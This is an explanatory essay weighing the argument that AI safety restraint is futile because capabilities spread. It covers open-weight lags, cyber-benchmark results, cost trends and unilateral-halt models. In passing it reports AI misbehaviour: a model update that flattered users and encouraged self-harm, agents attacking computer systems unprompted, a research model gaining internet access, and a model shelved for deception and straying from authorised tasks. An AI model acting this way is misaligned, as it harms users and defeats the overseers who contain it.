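# Does open access to powerful AI make safety efforts futile?

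## What does the argument say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software and plan experiments can also help people break into computer networks or make weapons. Developers respond by training models to refuse harmful requests, watching how customers use them, keeping some models to themselves, and occasionally slowing their own work. The futility argument is that none of this achieves anything lasting, because too many others can build the same models and some give theirs away. People raise it in disputes over whether companies should publish their models and whether anyone should pause AI development.

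In its strongest form, the argument is roughly that a company can delay some attacks by withholding a dangerous model but cannot prevent any. Suppose a company decides not to release a model that could guide a beginner through an attack on a power grid. Its rivals have made no such promise, and before long one of them has an equally capable model. Then somebody publishes a comparable model for download, and nobody can take it back. A government or a large criminal group doesn't have to wait for that, because it can pay for its own model, steal one, or hire experts. The delay therefore mostly affects people with little money, and the company gives up income and influence to achieve it.

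Written out in steps:

1. Several actors can build powerful AI.
2. If one of them halts, the others remain free to go on.
3. Capabilities spread, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.
4. Actors with capital get a dangerous capability early, whatever any one developer does.
5. So restraint only delays misuse.
6. So safety efforts are futile.

The first four steps are claims about the world, and most are matters of degree (how many actors, how fast the spread, how early). Step 5 summarizes them fairly. Step 6 is a different kind of claim, and most of the argument's problems are in the inference from the earlier steps to this one.

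### Open-weight and closed models

Step 3 depends on how developers release models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, produced by a long and expensive training process. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term because most such releases leave out the training data or the full code. Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch but can retrain it for a new purpose, which is the ability that matters for misuse.

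A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the power to monitor, withdraw or update the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the downloaded copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the model. A developer also cannot see what people do with those copies or cut off a user who abuses them.

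The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only where other people choose to install it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these powers. As an example, Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open-weight models despite a licence that forbade it.

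Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call open release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This supports step 3, and it also gives a developer who is unsure about a model a reason to wait. People who cite irreversibility as grounds for giving up tend to overlook that reason.

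Open-weight models that come close to the most capable models of their time are large, and running and retraining them takes a good deal of computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Even after the weights are public, an attacker with little money may have to wait for a smaller or cheaper model of the same ability.

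### The missing premise

Step 6 follows from step 5 only if we also assume that delay has no value, which people who make the argument rarely say outright. A fire door only delays a fire, typically for half an hour or an hour, and its value depends on what people do in that time.

The gap is easy to miss because three separate claims tend to run together:

- *Restraint prevents nothing.* Everyone who would misuse a capability gets it in the end.
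- *Restraint delays only the poor.* Well-resourced attackers find a substitute (another model or tool that does the same job) at once, and low-resource attackers wait.
- *The delay has no value.* The world is no better off for the wait.

Some notation helps to keep them apart. Let d(W) be the number of months by which restraint delays well-resourced attackers, and d(L) the number for low-resource attackers. Let v(W) and v(L) be the harm that each month of delay averts. Then the benefit of restraint is roughly

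d(W) × v(W) + d(L) × v(L).

The claim that restraint prevents nothing means that both delays are finite, and the claim that it delays only the poor means that d(W) is zero. Someone can accept both and still be left with d(L) × v(L), which is zero only if delaying low-resource attackers by a month averts no harm at all. Granting that restraint only briefly postpones misuse by those with capital therefore leaves open the value of delaying everyone else, which is where the main reply to the argument begins.

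v(L) could be zero if the same people carried out the same attacks a year later against a world that had done nothing to prepare. It could even be negative. Many arguments for withholding a model assume that delay gives defenders time, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that defenders with few resources may be among those who wait longest for it. These possibilities are reasons to estimate v(L), which an appeal to inevitability alone does not do.

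Restraint also has drawbacks, and someone could reasonably think its benefit is real but too small to justify them. That position differs from the claim that restraint is futile, and defending it requires estimates of how large the benefit and the drawbacks are.

The argument also shifts from "restraint" to "safety efforts" in step 6. The earlier steps concern halting and withholding, but some safety efforts don't depend on keeping a model away from anyone, such as repairing the software that runs a power grid or developing a training method that rivals can copy. These could still be useful even if delay were not.

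### Misuse and loss of control

The harm discussed so far comes from people who intend it. The other case is loss of control, in which the harm comes from an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "loss of control scenario" only for the extreme version, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models and the loss of control over automated AI development as separate problems, each with its own research agenda.

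The futility argument applies differently to misuse and to loss of control. For misuse, a unilateral halt (a stop by one developer or country without agreement from the rest) removes one possible source of a capability, but an attacker may turn to another. Loss of control can happen without an attacker if a well-meaning developer trains a system badly, so a developer that stops building at least removes the danger from its own future systems.

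How much a unilateral halt helps depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one of them does is about 41%, and it falls to about 34% if one developer drops out. If each developer's chance is instead 95%, disaster is almost certain with either five developers or four, so a single halt makes almost no difference. This calculation is crude, because rivals may speed up to win the absent company's customers, and developers who share methods will tend to share mistakes. People who disagree about unilateral halts may really disagree about how hard it is to build a safe system.

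It is less clear that open weights make loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that it belongs there. They promise to add it if evidence appears. Open release could plausibly have some effect, since whoever runs a downloaded model decides how closely to watch it and is not bound by the original developer's precautions. But that is a conjecture about more capable systems, whereas anyone can already strip the safeguards from an open model and misuse it.

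### Who makes the argument, and to what end

The argument dates back to at least 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version, apparently without endorsing it. In his version, which Grace (2022) quotes in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, and researchers reply that if a technology is feasible "somebody, somewhere, will be motivated to pursue it".

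In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the argument about loss of control. He says humanity cannot simply decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors refrain, he writes, that "just delays this time limit", and only a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth would lift it.

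Yudkowsky concludes from this that ordinary restraint is far too weak, not that restraint is useless. *AGI Ruin* argues that the first group with a controllable AGI has to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the world's specialised AI chips, which he offers to show how much power is required, not as a plan. In 2023 he called for an international ban on large training runs. He also treats AI alignment (making AI act as people intend) as a problem that someone must solve before the deadline, and on that view a later deadline is plainly better.

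The team behind Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, takes the opposite extreme position. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the course of technology, and that barriers "only delay the inevitable". They cite simultaneous inventions, such as the method of smelting aluminium that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886. They also cite failed controls, such as the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

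Grace lists several valuable technologies that societies have held back, including human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning offers no quick competitive advantage and that one generation is too short a test. They may be right, but a generation would be a very long delay for AI, and they allow that delay may be possible. Their advice to hurry rests on a separate claim, that full automation will bring cures and abundance that far outweigh its drawbacks, so waiting does harm. They thus openly state the premise missing from the futility argument, in a stronger form than that argument needs. For a reader who doubts this premise, the history of aluminium is no reason to hurry.

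The case for open models does not require the claim that restriction is pointless. That claim tempts defenders of openness because, if attackers will have the capability anyway, withholding weights burdens only honest users. Tse and colleagues base their case on outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power, and they still want more cautious testing before an open release than before a closed one. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, calls for a law that would force companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, believing this would slow the leading developers down.

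Those developers more often use the argument to explain why they must stay in the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Yet he evidently thought some delays were very valuable, because in the same essay he called for denying those countries advanced chips for a few years so that democracies could build more carefully.

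By September, Amodei wanted to slow the frontier itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. These reasons affect how useful extra time would be, though neither makes the rivals fewer or weaker. Amodei recalls that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because of the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

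Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that because many actors can build powerful AI (step 1), it matters enormously how they build it, which is nearly the reverse of step 6. In a statement that the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted in June 2026, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

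Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, met the futility argument as one objection among many. She takes three from the writer Scott Alexander: a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful people, worldwide coordination is too hard, and pressing for it would alienate friends in the industry. To these Grace adds seven more that she has heard:

- Slowing is futile, since "you'll probably just die a few years later".
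- Too few people can be persuaded that the risk is real.
- Humanity cannot do without powerful AI for ever.
- Fast progress is actually safer.
- Particular ways of slowing down, such as refusing to work on AI capabilities, cost more than they gain.
- Advanced AI would reduce other threats to human survival.
- Regulators know too little to regulate well.

She answers the futility objection mostly by criticizing a habit of thought. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as "essentially zero time". She admits that this may be unfair to them. She thinks a delay of a couple of years could plausibly be worth having, since research continues in the meantime and both politics and public opinion can shift. She leaves open whether any particular attempt to slow AI is a good idea, but tentatively leans towards yes.

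## How fast do frontier capabilities spread?

The premise that capabilities spread is true, and they spread quickly. Since 2024, the best open-weight models have mostly trailed the best public closed models by two to ten months, depending on who measures the lag and which test they use. This lag matters to the futility argument because it is roughly how long a capability exists only behind a company's own safeguards.

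### How to measure a lag

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score on a test and find the date a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

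A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Two sound measurements a month apart can therefore differ by a month even if neither side has released anything. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the level open models are at now, so it can't be used to predict when open models will reach today's frontier. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, and nobody knows yet how long open models will take to make up those 31 points.

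Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the leading open models trailed the best closed models by three months on average, or about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the analysis for Epoch in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found a gap of four months and 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

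Lags tend to look longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, than on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model's score overstate its ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. On a public set of software repairs, it scored 75%, six points behind GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, it scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Training on public questions may not explain the whole difference, because the private test may simply be harder. Easy tests can also hide a lag. On three public sets of mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 and all its American rivals scored at least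 95%.

### The British cyber study

General scores are only a rough guide to dangerous ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the most detailed public study of how far open-weight models lag in that skill.

AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude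 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

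AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months based on the two tests together. Its internal tests had given a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

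AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. When a model stalls, it is also hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. The network has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against extending these results to other capabilities.

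In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open model GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before those jumps, so we can't use its lag to predict how long open models would need to make similar ones.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the two government institutes, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The assessment also included ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never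 achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The security firm Irregular came to a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open models over long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set of problems.

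The joint assessment was preliminary and did not estimate the lag in months. The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 never refused to attack a target in the tests. For a malicious user without special access, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the American models was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

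Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, shows how much a model's lag depends on the skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities. It was still behind at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 54% on ExploitBench, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and finished 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour test of attack development.

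CAISI had earlier measured 57% on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, one of the models behind the April jumps. If the two scores are comparable, an open-weight developer came close to that level in about four months, but they may well not be comparable, since CAISI ran its own version of the test. Across a broader set of cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months.

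### Is the gap narrowing?

| Source | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
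| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI's cyber results do suggest that the gap is narrowing. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on outside data, also described a gap that had shrunk over two years, to between four and eight months. On Epoch's general index, the gap widened between October and May, but by so little that the change could be noise. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarizing Epoch's May analysis, gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points, which includes the October figure.

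Raschka lists release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026. These lags show no clear trend. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation is doubtful because no other series in the table is falling toward zero.

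Open models seem to be keeping pace with the frontier more than catching up to it. When frontier progress speeds up, a constant four-month lag means a growing gap in ability, because more progress happens in those four months.

All these figures understate the gap because they count from the day a closed model became public. Its developer had it before then, and some models never go on general release. Suppose a company has a model for three months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release. The published lag is four months, but the capability took seven months to spread from its developer to anyone who wanted it. The extra time is more useful if the developer tells others what is coming, because defenders cannot prepare for a capability they haven't heard of.

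Open-weight developers hold models back too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. These delays lengthen the lag for people who download models, but they don't make the developers less capable. A government that can get early access from such a company is closer to the frontier than the table implies.

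### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published a model, because the cost of training one to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple account of why. An investment of i dollars buys b computing operations, and b operations produce a model with performance p:

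b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. As both improve over time, reaching a given performance p takes less investment, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment i also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

The same improvements therefore help everyone at once. In one illustration, a large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X", then a mid-sized company manages it, and finally an individual can afford it. By then, the large investor is far ahead with something better. Leaders also extend their advantage by spending more, so frontier models become more expensive to train even as existing capabilities get cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost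 up to $100 million in 2023.

Staying ahead is very valuable to a business but does less to contain misuse. If a model is capable enough to attack a power grid, it can still do so after the leading developers have built better ones, unless they use those better models to protect the grid. Pilz and colleagues recommend this defense but doubt that it would work everywhere. They worry particularly about biotechnology, where a strong model might not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one had helped design.

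If a capability costs $100 million today and the cost halves every 8 months, it will cost $100 million × 2^(−t/8) after t months. The cost reaches $1 million when 2^(t/8) = 100. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.64, that takes 8 × 6.64, or about 53 months.

The 8-month figure is only illustrative, and the evidence suggests that costs fall slightly faster. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which implies a halving roughly every 6.3 months. They also cite a company's claim to have matched GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the price, which implies a halving about every 7.2 months. Both figures are old, and the first is for a much simpler kind of model. For a current estimate, the best substitute for training cost is the price of using a model. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model that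 meets GPT-4's standard has fallen to about a sixtieth of its level 45 months earlier, which implies a halving about every 7.6 months.

If the cost halves every 7.6 months instead of every 8, the $100 million capability costs $1 million after about 51 months. If it halves every 6.3 months, that takes about 42. The price of using a model is an imperfect measure of the cost of training one, because it also depends on competition and how much profit a company wants. Prices can also rise, as they did when DeepSeek more than doubled some of its charges in August 2026. But with any halving time in this range, the drop to $1 million takes around four years.

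Four years is about ten times as long as the open-weight lag. Someone with $1 million who had to train the model independently would wait years for a capability they could get within months if others published model weights. Step 3 of the futility argument treats the spread of capabilities almost as a natural process. The slow spread through independent training is hard to stop, but the faster spread depends on which models a small number of companies choose to publish.

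In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible targets for restrictions. One is the frontier, meaning the best systems at any given time, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can plausibly track. The other is a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack the American power grid, however old or small the model that provides it. Restrictions on a fixed capability have to cover more people and cheaper equipment every year.

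Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. For the same reason, Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement, though they might limit who can build a frontier model.

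Toner concludes that trying to deny dangerous capabilities to terrorists indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective. This supports step 5 of the futility argument, that restraint only delays misuse. But Toner thinks the delay is valuable and favours keeping new frontier models private for a while so that defenders can prepare.

### Routes from the frontier to everyone else

The cost calculations describe how capabilities spread through independent development. Employees take ideas with them when they change companies, and rivals often make the same discovery in parallel. Secrecy slows this down. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Computing cost is a weaker barrier for some specialised tools. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about a thousandth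 of GPT-3's computing power, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Publication is faster, but it depends on a few developers. On 3 December 2026 the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese one. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the most capable downloadable model would have been about six months behind instead of three, which is still a short delay.

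A capability can also spread without its developer publishing anything, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July 2026 the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial" scale.

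The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If so, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of the blocked skill to open models. This is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. CAISI found that its hacking ability matched a closed model from February 2026, while its general ability matched one from December 2025.

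Distillation weakens the claim that one company's restraint has no effect on its rivals. Rivals can train on a model's outputs only if the company makes the model available, so holding it back may slow them somewhat too. How much depends on how heavily they rely on distillation, which outsiders can only guess at.

A state that steals the weights of an unreleased model gets frontier capabilities without any lag and without the developer's safeguards. Good security is the only obstacle. Such a state has little reason to share the weights, however, so theft mainly benefits well-resourced attackers. Capabilities also spread when someone with an account at a closed developer resells access to people the developer would have turned away or who live where it doesn't operate. These buyers still get a model with its filters on, and they lose access if the developer notices and closes the account.

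### What an open model costs to run

Large models cost money to run, even when they are free to download. Forkast (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes of fast memory while running. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip of the kind CAISI rented to test GLM-5.2, holds 141 gigabytes. Storing Kimi K3 would take ten of them, and running it would require more memory.

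Smaller open models are less capable, but they improve quickly. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home may therefore wait considerably longer than the open-weight lag, but far less than the four years that training one from scratch would take.

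Professional developers face these costs too. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of respondents named the cost of computing or infrastructure as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. Nearly as many named the difficulty of installing and running the models.

People without the hardware to run an open model can pay a company to run it for them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, which almost anybody can afford. But because the model runs on the company's computers, the company can keep records or refuse service, as the developer of a closed model can. An attacker can look for a host that doesn't vet its customers, or rent servers and install the model on them, which costs more and takes some skill.

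In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Many low-resource attackers could afford that, but the people directing the model in this case were researchers who knew what to ask for.

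## What does stopping alone achieve?

Step 2 of the futility argument is correct: when one developer stops, the others can continue. But if the developer that stops is ahead, it still delays further advances until a rival catches up. A company level with its rivals causes no such delay unless its absence slows them down.

### A leader and a follower

A small model shows how these two effects combine. It is only an illustration. Suppose a leader is L months ahead of its one follower and halts for H months, where H is at least L. The follower keeps its usual speed until it draws level, which takes L months, and the frontier does not move in that time. After that the follower has nobody to copy or chase, and it loses a share k of its speed. In the remaining H − L months it makes only (1 − k)(H − L) months of progress. Without the halt the frontier would have advanced by H months, so the delay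 is

H − (1 − k)(H − L) = L + k(H − L).

If the leader is 4 months ahead and halts for 12 months, the delay is 4 months if the follower keeps its full speed and 8 months if it slows to half speed. The table gives other cases, in months.

| Lead (L) | Halt (H) | Share of speed lost (k) | Delay to the frontier | Follower's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
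| 0 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns add up to the length of the halt because every month of it either delays the frontier or becomes part of the follower's new lead. People can therefore agree on what a halt would do and still disagree about whether it is wise. A company with no lead barely delays the frontier by halting unless k is large. In the table, a year-long halt by such a company delays the frontier by about five weeks.

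If the leading developer halts for less time than its lead, it resumes before any rival catches up, so the halt delays progress at the frontier by its full length.

Stopping also delays some well-resourced attackers. A state that would have stolen or rented the leader's next model can't do so if nobody has trained it. A state that builds its own models loses only the amount set by k. The claim that restraint delays only poorly resourced attackers therefore fits a company that withholds a finished model better than a leader that stops training new ones.

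The model leaves out what happens when the halt ends. One contributor to *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older online debate, expects progress to partly catch up to its previous trend. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the critical period just before it would be shorter.

### Would the followers slow down?

No leading developer has stopped for long enough for anyone to measure k, so the evidence is indirect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an American slowdown to slow China as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause, has similarly argued, in a personal capacity, that without American frontier research to imitate, other countries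 would take longer to reach the same insights.

Even Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leading company would probably slow the others down by giving up its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) prompts other companies to race too.

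On the other hand, followers also do their own research, and distillation explains only part of what they can do. A halt also frees customers, investors and perhaps staff to move to a rival, which could make k negative. At k = −0.25, the delay in the first row of the table falls from 4 months to 2. If the follower slows as soon as the leader stops, rather than after catching up, the delay becomes L + kH, which is 10 months for the case in the second row.

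Both L and k are probably larger between countries than between neighbouring companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two American companies that each do their own frontier research also depend on each other less than a company that distils another's models depends on that company. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if one company has a lead of 1 month over its rivals and k is 0.1, a year's halt by that company delays the frontier by about 2 months. If the United States has a lead of 6 months over China and k is 0.25, a year's halt by the whole country delays the frontier by 7.5 months.

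The argument that stopping alone is futile is nearly right about frontier AI development for a single company with close competitors, but it is much weaker for a country with a real lead.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped or delayed something on their own in 2026, but in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

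OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

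During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

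On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company wanted time to improve the security around its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, he said, and it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety and security work.

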